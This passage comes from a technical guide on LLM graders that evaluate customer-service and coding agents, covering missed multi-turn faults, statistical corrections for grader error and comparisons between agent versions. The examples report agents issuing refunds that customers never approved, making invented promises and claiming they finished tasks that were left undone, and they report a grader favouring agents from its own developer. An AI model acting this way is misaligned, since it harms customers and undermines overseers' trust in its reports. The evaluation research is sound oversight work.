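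The free-text field should supply ideas for new criteria rather than verdicts. Subramanian's graders detected side effects poorly when asked about them in general terms, and this field is even less specific. If the notes repeatedly mention refunds that customers had not agreed to, the shop can write a criterion about consent and validate it like any other.

### Faults that span several turns

Suppose the kettle customer asks for a refund, then says, "Hold off for now, the lid might still be in the box." The customer asks two questions about other kettles and ends with "OK, thanks." The agent takes this as approval, refunds $80 and correctly says that the money can take ten business days. The amount is right, and the reply meets all four criteria in the refund rubric. Someone can spot the mistake only by comparing the refund with what the customer said three turns earlier.

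Zhang and colleagues found many faults of this kind. In one scenario, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, then about its caffeine and whether it is stronger than a latte, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The agent has to remember which proposal the customer is accepting and at what price. They roughly rated the grader's chance of catching each type of fault: medium for a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, low for phantom items in the cart, very low for confirmation errors, and close to zero when the agent lost track of a proposal.

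According to these ratings, confirmation errors were among the faults that the grader almost never caught, yet 105 of its 125 notes concerned confirmation or other guardrails. The ratings may describe what the system recorded rather than what the grader could recognise, or many of the notes may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues blame the rubric and the gate for most of the misses, so the study is weaker evidence about multi-turn faults than about the other two causes.

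The evidence is better for the repair, which is to show the grader the whole transcript. Mohammadi's grader had to see all of it to detect faults that left the reply unchanged. A grader that reads only the last reply would also miss the premature kettle refund.

Even with a transcript, the grader has to work out the current state itself. By the fifth turn of a coffee order, it has to account for every addition, removal and change of size. Zhang and colleagues suggest supplying the cart before and after each turn, the proposal awaiting confirmation, any allergies the customer has declared, and whether a handoff to staff is in progress. Alternatively, the grader could look up the cart with the tool the agent uses. Both ideas are untested.

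Code can sometimes do the comparison instead. The ordering agent also quoted wrong totals. A wrong total looks like an error in a single reply, but finding it requires checking the price against the cart, which a few lines of code can do exactly. In the scripted kettle scenario, the team knows that the customer never approved the refund, so code can check that the refunds table is empty. A grader is more useful on unscripted conversations, where it has to judge whether a customer who said "OK, thanks" was agreeing.

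### Claims that the sources do not support

A grader can miss a small fault even when it is given more of the record. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time to REFLECT* on research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report with citations. Their benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs of records. To make each pair, a language model receives an agent's record, the definition of one type of fault and the place to insert it. The model rewrites only that step or passage, and the change has to be small and plausible so that clumsy writing or extra length doesn't reveal the fault.

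Two annotators then checked that the edited version contained the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit introduced no other major fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86. The faults include searching in circles, ignoring evidence, calling the wrong tool, citing a source that does not support the claim, and drifting off topic.

Each grader scored the original and the edited version separately, and succeeded only if the original's score was higher. The best graders succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of faults in the final report. Guessing would succeed less than 50% of the time because ties count as failures. With ratings from 1 to 5, ties are likely when two long records differ in one place, and a grader that gave every record the same score would get 0%. Qwen3-32B got 0% on the reasoning faults. A grader may also have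 detected some faults but not treated them as serious enough to lower a rating, so these figures are not detection rates in the usual sense.

Some types of fault were harder for graders to detect than others. The table shows how often four graders gave the original a higher score than the version with a tool-use fault.

| Grader | Wrong tool (11 pairs) | Wrong arguments, dropped constraints or irrelevant results (67 pairs) | Claims without support in the sources (54 pairs) |
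|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 49% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64% | 60% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 28% | 22% |

All four did best on wrong tools, though with only 11 pairs the exact percentages mean little. GPT-5 mini did slightly better on unsupported claims. The general pattern is probably due to how much the grader has to read. It can spot a wrong tool by comparing one call with the user's request. To catch a bad citation, it must find the cited source among earlier tool results and read it. If a claim has no citation, the grader must search every source to confirm that none supports it. An unsupported claim also reads just as well as a supported one, which may be why Mohammadi's step-checking grader missed most of the invented promises.

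Splitting the record into pieces helped considerably. For process faults, the grader received the record up to a certain point and scored only the next step. For report faults, it scored one passage.

| Fault and grader | Whole record, overall score | Whole record, rubric | One piece, overall score | One piece, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process, GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Process, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
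| Report, GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Report, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

For process faults, most of the improvement came from having the grader read one step at a time, and adding the rubric to that didn't help further. For reports, neither change alone raised either grader's success rate above 40%, but together they raised both to about 56%. A rubric can also make a grader worse. On process faults, Qwen3-32B succeeded 34.3% of the time when it gave one overall score per step, but only 21.4% of the time with the rubric. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that weaker models struggle to read a long record while keeping several ratings separate.

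These gains may not fully carry over to a real pipeline. A grader that scores only the altered step is shown it directly, but a team doesn't know in advance which step is faulty. It would have to grade every step, and each extra verdict could be a false alarm. REFLECT's pairs do not measure that risk. Graders that read the whole record were better at noticing shallow reflection and drift off topic, so a team that switches entirely to grading single steps will miss some of those failures.

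The shop could add a small code check for unsupported claims. Its rubric already requires the grader to quote the words that decide each verdict. The grader could also quote the policy text or tool result that supports each promise in the reply, and code could confirm that the quote appears in the record. If the agent invents a courier collection, the grader will have no supporting text to quote. The grader could still quote an irrelevant sentence, so the shop would need to test the check on replies with deliberately added unsupported promises before relying on it.

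### Subjects that the grader does not know

Even with the right criterion and all the evidence, a grader can fail because it cannot recognise a correct answer. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) describes this problem in tests of coding agents. ("AX" stands for agent experience, or how well such agents work with a company's technology.) If the model that writes the code lacks information about a software library, the grading model probably has similar gaps. Under a criterion like "uses the SDK correctly", where the SDK is the vendor's developer toolkit, the grader relies on its incomplete information about correct use and passes code that doesn't work.

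The kettle shop's grader could miss a similar mistake about payments. Suppose the agent says, "I've cancelled the charge, so the $80 will never leave your account." A payment company can cancel a card charge only before it settles, and the charge for a delivered kettle will usually have settled days ago. Someone in the shop's finance team would spot the mistake immediately, but a grader might accept the sentence as a friendly way to describe a refund.

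Microsoft recommends writing the missing knowledge into the criteria. Each check gets explicit conditions for passing, failing, and being skipped as not applicable. For example, a check for exposed passwords and keys passes if the program loads them from environment variables or a secrets manager, fails if they appear as text in the source code, and is skipped if the program uses none. The shop could write: "Card payments settle within two days. After that, FAIL any claim that the agent cancelled the charge."

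Someone who knows the subject has to write or correct these notes. A model that does not know the library will draft plausible checks that approve the wrong code. Microsoft also reports that a small grader with detailed criteria can match a leading model with vague ones at a fraction of the cost. That would make the extra writing worthwhile, but Microsoft is drawing on its team's experience and gives no figures. The high agreement in APEX-Agents and SkillForgeBench, where experts wrote or revised the criteria, is consistent with Microsoft's claim but does not prove it.

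Microsoft suggests testing new criteria by grading 5 to 10 real outputs whose correct verdicts the team already knows. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but the sample is far too small to estimate accuracy. If a grader gets all ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on similar outputs still extends to 31%.

Microsoft wanted to check whether generated projects used recent versions of a library, but its small grader could not reliably compare version numbers, however the team phrased the criterion. The team wrote a tool to compare them, so the grader only had to identify which version the project used. The grader also made arithmetic errors when it combined verdicts into a total score, so the team moved that calculation to code as well. The results had looked plausible, so each problem led to a week of bad data.

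Telling a grader to be harsher can help it catch more failures, but it is not a full substitute for giving it more information. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested graders on research proposals that experts had judged sound or unsound. With a standard prompt, the older model Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also 25.6% of the sound ones. Its Youden index improved from 0.05 to 0.30, but it still missed almost half of the unsound proposals.

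Some expertise is hard to write down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the strongest models on general agent tasks.

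With 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been guessing. The human figure is also an estimate. Baig and colleagues calculated it by taking each proposal's score from a researcher in the other discussion pair. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

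Lack of expertise may not be the whole explanation. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, whereas a model that only lacked expertise would score near 50%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. A clearer rubric might correct that, but they have not shown this.

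Agreement between the researchers rose from 53% to 68% after they had discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues had kept only the strongly confident answers. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others concerned whether a technique would work. This suggests that a team can also ask its own experts to explain such disagreements aloud, then add their reasons to the rubric as domain notes. If the experts cannot give a reason that someone else could apply, they should keep making that judgement themselves until a grader has matched their verdicts on new cases.

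## Can a pass rate be corrected for grader error?

A team that knows how often its grader misses bad runs and flags good ones can correct the overall pass rate for those errors. This is useful for estimating how often the agent fails. But the correction can't show which runs the grader misjudged, so it doesn't help with a gate that blocks a release on a single flag.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

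Rogan and Gladen worked out the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It reverses Collot and colleagues' equation, *y* = *Dx* + *F*(1 − *x*), which gives the flagged rate *y* from the true failure rate *x*, the detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *F*. Subtracting *F* from both sides gives *y* − *F* = (*D* − *F*)*x*, so

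*x* = (*y* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*).

To get the true failure rate, the team subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and divides by the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The grader from the 200-run example has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it flags 23% of the refund agent's runs, the true failure rate is (0.23 − 0.10)/(0.75 − 0.10) = 20%, and the pass rate rises from 77% to 80%.

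The correction is small here because the missed bad runs and the false alarms nearly cancel out. They cancel exactly when *F*/(*F* + 1 − *D*), or 29%, of runs are bad. If fewer are bad, the grader flags too many runs, and the raw pass rate makes the agent look worse than it is. For example, if 5% of runs were bad, the grader would flag 13%. If more than 29% are bad, it flags too few, and the agent looks better than it is. If half were bad, it would flag 43%.

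With these error rates, the flagged rate should lie between 10%, when every run is good, and 75%, when every run is bad. If the grader flags only 5% of a new batch, the formula gives a failure rate of −7.7%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if all 200 runs in a batch were good, the grader would raise 20 false alarms on average, and 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time. More likely, the false-alarm rate on these runs is below 10%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, also treat an impossible result as a sign that the error rates don't fit the data. Some studies that use the formula, such as *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on fault detection in machinery, replace negative results with zero. On the shop's dashboard, that would show a perfect pass rate instead of warning the team that the error rates may be wrong.

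A pass rate can't be corrected if the gate flags nothing, because the formula then estimates a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues point this out about the ordering agent's gate, which flagged nothing.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The shop's 75% comes from only 40 bad runs and its 10% from 160 good ones. The correction passes on the uncertainty in both figures and magnifies it. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

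[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + *x*²*D*(1 − *D*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *x*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀] / (*D* − *F*)²,

where *n* is the number of newly graded runs, *m*₁ is the number of labelled bad runs and *m*₀ is the number of labelled good ones. The three terms in the numerator come from the flagged rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the grader flags 23% of 2,000 new runs. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, the estimated failure rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Including the uncertainty in the error rates raises the margin to 7.6 points. Grading an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 7.1 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

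Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) build their confidence intervals on this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. To make the intervals more reliable when there are few labels, they add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each labelled group, make a similar adjustment to the newly graded runs, and shift the interval's centre slightly. For the shop, this gives an interval of 12% to 28%. In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 graded runs, their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw flagged rate almost never did, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

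Accurate intervals can still be wide. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide on average. A corrected rate can also depend heavily on a few labels. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa, or 5.3%. The correction lowered that to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of the uncertainty came from the test's false-positive rate, which was based on one positive result among 32 people without HIV, and a second positive would have made the corrected rate negative.

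The mix of good and bad runs the team labels affects the corrected pass rate's margin of error. If the shop labelled 100 of each instead of 40 bad and 160 good, the margin would be slightly wider, at 8.2 points instead of 7.6. Most runs are good, so an error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects more runs than an error in the estimated rate of missed failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, then using the grader's error rates on those to decide how many more of each to label.

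The Youden index matters even more, because the formula divides every error by it. An index of 0.65 multiplies an error by about 1.5, and an index of 0.2 multiplies it by 5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises teams to report the index with its confidence interval and to treat corrected rates with more caution as the index falls.

Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than the corrected pass rate. If the shop's 200 labelled runs are a random sample of the runs it wants to measure, the 40 bad ones give a failure rate of 20% with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. Adding 2,000 graded runs and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction makes the estimate less precise. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a grader is equally accurate on good and bad runs, that accuracy must be at least 89% for the corrected estimate to be more precise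 than labels alone at a 20% failure rate, and about 96% at a 5% failure rate. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses the labels as the starting point. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of reliable measurements. For the shop, the predictions are the grader's verdicts and the measurements are human labels on a random sample of the same runs. The estimate is

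(flagged rate in the large set) − (flagged rate in the labelled sample − bad rate in the labelled sample).

The term in the second pair of brackets is the grader's average bias. In the shop's labelled sample, the grader flagged 23% of runs and people called 20% bad, so the bias is 3 percentage points. If the grader flags 25% of the other runs, the estimated failure rate is 22%. The method doesn't need separate detection and false-alarm rates. The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample.

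A poor grader can still add more noise than information, so *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight, λ. The shop's estimate becomes the bad rate in the labelled sample plus λ times the difference between the two flagged rates. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value for the shop's grader is about 0.53.

The next table compares the methods for 200 randomly chosen labels and 2,000 other graded runs. The grader flagged 23% of each set, and every method gives a failure rate of 20%.

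| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.6 points |
| Labels alone | 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 4.5 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled runs come from the same population as the rest.

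With an unlimited number of graded runs and the best λ, the labels are worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many as they would be alone, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. The shop's grader has a ρ of 0.62, so the gain is 1/(1 − 0.38) = 1.6, and 200 labels do the work of about 320. A ρ of 0.9 would give a gain of 5.3.

When the grader and the labellers mark about the same share of runs as bad, ρ is close to Cohen's kappa, so a team can use a published kappa to roughly estimate the gain. The grader in APEX-Agents had a kappa of 0.96, which corresponds to a gain of almost 13. But like kappa, ρ falls when failures are rare. If 5% of the shop's runs were bad and the grader's error rates stayed the same, ρ would be 0.42 and the gain only 1.2.

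Estimating the best λ from a small set of labels also adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the tuned method beats labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, recommends building the interval by resampling the data when labels are few. When runs come in groups, such as five runs of each scenario, it uses each group's average. It also warns that an ordinary interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so the team shouldn't keep labelling until the interval looks narrow enough.

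A simpler method gives much of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises teams to use the grader's scores to organise the human sample first, and to add a statistical correction only if it improves the result enough to be worthwhile. The shop could draw 46 of the 200 runs it labels at random from those the grader flagged and 154 from those it passed, matching the 23% flagged overall. The plain average of the labels would then have a margin of about 4.5 points, the same as the best result in the table. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also allocates more human ratings to the kinds of evaluation where the grader predicts people's ratings poorly. If the shop labels a larger share of some groups than others, it has to weight each group's results by that group's share of all runs.

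### The limit on saved labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, under certain conditions, a grader can't cut the number of labels a team needs by more than half. The main condition is that the grader agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. ρ² is then at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2.

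Suppose an agent fails 50 of 1,000 runs and the grader makes 50 mistakes, so it agrees with the labels on 95% of runs. At best, the grader catches all 50 bad runs and wrongly flags 50 good ones, so half of its flags are false. Then ρ² is 0.47 and the gain is 1.9, which is not enough to halve the labelling work. If some of the mistakes are missed failures, the gain is smaller.

The proof covers pass/fail verdicts, labels from a random sample, and methods that give unbiased estimates without modelling how the verdicts depend on the content of each run. Under those conditions, no such method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graders that give probabilities, but that limit applies only to prediction-powered inference.

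The limit is higher for graders that make fewer mistakes than the agent. If the grader's error rate is a fraction ε of the agent's failure rate, the gain is at most 2/ε. The shop's grader misjudges 13% of runs and the agent fails 20%, so ε is 0.65 and the maximum gain is 3.1, about twice what the grader achieves. The grader saves least when the agent is nearly good enough to release. At a 5% failure rate, the grader would misjudge 11% of runs, more than the agent fails, so the limit of 2 would apply.

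In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chat replies, the gains were often well below 2. With pass/fail verdicts, they exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof also applies to newer models, because it depends on the relation between the grader's accuracy and the agent's success rate. The limit does not apply to a stronger grader if checking a run is much easier than doing the task. That is plausible for a rubric with definite facts, such as the $80 and the ten business days.

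### Reusing old error rates

Fresh labels for every batch are expensive, so a team will be tempted to measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid with the old error rates if the share of bad runs changes but the error rates do not. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 20% to 5%. The grader flags 13.25% of the new runs, and the correction gives exactly 5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old bias of 3 points and give 10.25%, about twice the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

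The error rates must also hold for the runs the team is now grading. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that teams commonly use the same grader and prompt on both sets of runs, but error rates also depend on what the grader reads. When Fiedler had one grader mark two models' answers to the same biology questions, its Youden index was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. On mathematics questions, the two figures were close, at 0.64 and 0.67.

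Improving an agent can change the grader's error rates even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the shop's grader catches 90% of wrong dates but only 30% of invented promises. If three-quarters of the labelled bad runs contained wrong dates and the rest invented promises, the overall detection rate was 75%. A developer then fixes most of the date errors. Now 10% of runs are bad, and three-quarters of those contain invented promises, so the detection rate is 45%. The grader flags 13.5% of runs. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives a failure rate of 5.4%, which is about half the true rate but would not look wrong to the team.

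To check for such a change, the shop could label a random sample of 200 new runs. About 20 would be bad, and if the grader flagged 9 of them, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 26% to 66%. That is too wide for a useful Rogan–Gladen correction, but the same 200 labels are enough for prediction-powered inference, which only requires an estimate of the grader's average bias on the new runs.

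## Can a grader decide which agent version is better?

Comparing two versions of an agent is harder than estimating how often one of them fails, because the grader's error rates may differ between the versions. Suppose the shop grades two versions of its refund agent with the same model, prompt and rubric. The old version succeeds in 70% of runs. The grader accepts 25% of its bad runs and flags 10% of its good ones, so the judged pass rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 70.5%. The new version succeeds in only 68% of runs, but its failures are more convincing. The grader still flags 10% of the good runs but now accepts 35% of the bad ones, so the judged pass rate is 0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.35 = 72.4%. The judged pass rate has risen by 1.9 percentage points even though the true success rate has fallen by 2.

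With 10,000 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the judged gain would run from 0.6 to 3.2 points, so more grading would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. The false-acceptance rate can rise without any change to the grader if the agent's mix of mistakes changes. The grader in the earlier example catches 90% of wrong dates but only 30% of invented promises, so its false-acceptance rate rises from 25% to 35% if wrong dates fall from 75% to 58% of the bad runs.

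### Shrinkage and differential error

Let *p* be a version's true success rate, *a* the grader's false-acceptance rate on that version's bad runs, and *f* its false-alarm rate on the good ones. The judged pass rate is *q* = (1 − *f*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*). With 1 for the old version and 2 for the new one, the judged difference is

*q*₂ − *q*₁ = *J*₁(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + δ,

where *J*₁ is the grader's Youden index on the old version and

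δ = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)(1 − *p*₂) − (*f*₂ − *f*₁)*p*₂.

The first term is the shrinkage in Collot and colleagues' equation. In the example, an index of 0.65 shrinks the loss of 2 points to 1.3. The second term, δ, is the differential error, caused by the change in the grader's error rates. False acceptance rose by 10 points on the 32% of runs that were bad, which adds 3.2 points. Together, the two terms give the judged gain of 1.9 points.

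Shrinkage alone leaves the better version ahead, provided the index is positive. Differential error can favour either version, and it doesn't shrink as the versions get closer in performance. A rise in false acceptance from 25% to just over 29% would hide the shop's 2-point loss, but hiding a 20-point loss would take a far larger change.

### Close pairs

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study, measured how often graders choose the worse of two agents. The study ran 25 agent configurations, using models from six companies, on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. Success rates ranged from 28% for Mistral Small to up to 87% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the benchmark verified success mostly with code. The main grader, Claude Opus 4.8, read each full transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored it from 1 to 7. Its instructions were to give most weight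 to policy and then to whether the agent had solved the problem.

The grader's ranking of the 25 configurations had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by verified success. But when two configurations' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the grader ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). When they were less than 5 points apart, it did so 45% of the time, which is close to chance. For gaps of 10 points or more, it did so in under 1% of 211 pairs. The high correlation comes mainly from these wider gaps, whereas a team deciding on a release is usually comparing two similar versions.

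The 31% has a wide 95% confidence interval, 12% to 50%, because many of the pairs share a model. The verified success rates have standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so in some close pairs the "worse" agent may not be worse. The study also doesn't separate differential error from ordinary grader noise, which alone would cause some wrong choices. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) similarly found that public results are often not enough to tell which of two closely ranked agents is better, and that using a different source of labels can change which agent a team would select.

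The other three graders that Bodhwani and colleagues tried were also unreliable on the strongest agents, and averaging all four still gave 27 wrong choices in 87. They got better results by making no choice when the gap between two agents' scores was within its sampling noise. This cut the error rate to about 15% on the close pairs that were still decided, but left between half and two-thirds of the close pairs without a winner. The shop can copy this rule if it has another way to decide the unresolved cases.

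### Satisfaction and success

Bodhwani and colleagues also asked three people to rate 150 τ²-bench conversations for satisfaction, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated at least 5 out of 7 (57.5%), compared with 57.3% of all 150. Conversations with high satisfaction ratings were therefore no more likely than the full set to be successful.

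With only 40 satisfying conversations, the confidence interval for the 57.5% runs from about 42% to 72%, so a modest link in either direction is possible. The result does show that a grader can agree closely with people's satisfaction ratings and still be a poor guide to success. One agent that the researchers cut off after six steps failed every task, yet the panel gave it an average of 4.6 out of 7, more than it gave five of the six versions that ran without such limits. The raters saw only the messages and were told to rate how the service felt, not its mechanics, so the result doesn't show that people are bad at judging success when they have the evidence.

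Graders with different evidence and instructions gave different results in the main experiment, where 40.2% of conversations had failed. One grader saw only the messages and rated each conversation as a customer would. Of the conversations it rated satisfying, 32.7% had failed, and its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as guessing. The main grader saw the tool calls and judged each conversation against the policy. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, and its AUROC was 0.73. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the main grader's better results to the extra evidence, but its instructions were also different, so comparing the two graders can't separate the effects of evidence and instructions. In Mohammadi's experiment, which varied the two separately, both mattered.

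Even a grader with the whole transcript can fail to notice that a task is unfinished. In one retail task, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to purple. The agent reported that both changes had gone through, and the main grader gave it 7 out of 7, but one order had never changed. A database check would have found the unchanged order.

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested a free structural check of whether each conversation had run to completion. It was slightly better than the grader at ranking configurations they had deliberately crippled, many of which stopped early. On the 25 ordinary configurations, its correlation with verified success was only 0.51, because 96.5% of failed conversations ended normally.

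The study also found self-preference. Compared with GPT-5.5's scores, Opus 4.8's scores favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points on the 7-point scale. Comparing two graders can't show whether Opus 4.8 was too generous to Claude agents or GPT-5.5 was too harsh on them. Both graders still gave the top three places to OpenAI agents, although the agent with the highest verified success ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The preference would matter more with a fixed pass mark, since 0.75 points could easily turn a fail into a pass.

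### Stronger agents and more convincing failures

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* measures differential error directly. The study covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The submissions all use the same simple agent software, but with different models and settings. Each agent wrote a patch (a proposed code change) for each of 250 issues. The graders saw the issue and the patch and predicted whether the patch would resolve the issue. The reference label came from running the project's tests.

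Before collecting the verdicts, the author chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The author planned to use four graders, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through, so the main results come from the other three. The table gives medians and ranges over the 35 agents, and the average error in the judged difference between the two versions in a pair.

| Grader | False acceptance | False alarms | Average comparison error |
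|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8–95%) | 10% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10–90%) | 13% | 2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2–69%) | 22% | 5.1 points |

Agents fail on different issues, and some issues are harder to judge, so false acceptance would vary somewhat even if a grader treated every agent alike. The study therefore compares agents' failed patches on the same issues. The more issues an agent solved, the more often graders accepted its failures, with an average correlation of 0.82. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The pattern held in a later test on eight versions of OpenHands, a different coding agent, with a correlation of 0.94, although the test reused the same 250 issues. Graders were also most lenient towards the strongest agent's failures in AgentRewardBench, the web runs that Lù and colleagues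 labelled.

The study doesn't show why this happens. A stronger agent may make mistakes that are harder to see in a patch. But its failures aren't simply near misses on easy issues, because graders accepted fewer failed patches on issues that many other agents had solved.

### What this does to release decisions

The differential error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs with three graders each). On average, the graders overstated the new version's advantage by 2.8 points. In eight comparisons, the grades showed a clear improvement that the test results did not confirm, and in three they missed an improvement that the test results showed. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was moved to a higher-effort setting and newer agent software. Its test-based success rate changed by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but it rose by 8.0 points when graded by GPT-5 mini and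 by 9.6 when graded by GPT-6 Sol, and both of those intervals excluded zero.

Six of the eight unconfirmed improvements also had a positive difference in the tests, so some may be real. No grader confidently mistook a better version for a worse one or the reverse. But the tests found no clear decline in any of the 20 pairs, so the study could not show how often a grader would approve a clearly worse version.

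Differential error sometimes helped. Simulated graders without it reached a different conclusion from the tests in about 33% of comparisons, against 18% for the real graders. Shrinkage hides real improvements, and most of the new versions were better, so leniency towards stronger agents made some of those improvements detectable again. The comparison in the shop's example goes wrong because the weaker version fails more convincingly. That won't usually happen if stronger agents tend to have the more convincing failures, but it could happen when a change only makes the agent sound more competent.

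The tests behind these results are an imperfect reference, since they can reject a correct patch over a detail that the issue never mentioned. GPT-5.5, given the maintainers' fix, reviewed a sample that included 175 failed patches most graders had accepted, and judged 41 of them correct. It disputed the test results about equally often for strong and weak agents, which suggests that incorrect test results don't explain the pattern. But GPT-5.5 is itself a language model, so its judgments may also be wrong. The planned human review has no results yet.

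The graders also had a difficult job because they saw neither the agent's transcript nor the tests, so their false-acceptance rate of 66% is little evidence of how well a grader would check a refund reply against a policy. The study has a single author, who keeps its code and original plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet repeat the analysis. GPT-6 Sol, one of the graders, also helped substantially with the design, analysis and writing.

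### When the grader applies a different standard

In the study's second dataset, one of the four graders confidently favoured the wrong agent. Two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each attempted 108 retail tasks from τ-bench four times. Based on the final state of the database, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-6 Sol's grades put it 17.8 points higher, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The other three graders favoured the right agent but overstated the gap.

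Part of the explanation is that the benchmark's policy forbids an agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. It averaged 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o. The database check doesn't test for this, but the grader was told to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected, and in none of the successful GPT-4o conversations it rejected.

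GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy and wrong only about the database outcome. If the shop gave its grader a general criterion such as "follows the policy", a new version that writes "Let me check that for you" while calling a tool could lose to an agent that gets fewer refunds right. The shop should decide whether the rule against writing during a tool call matters and, if so, give that rule a separate criterion.

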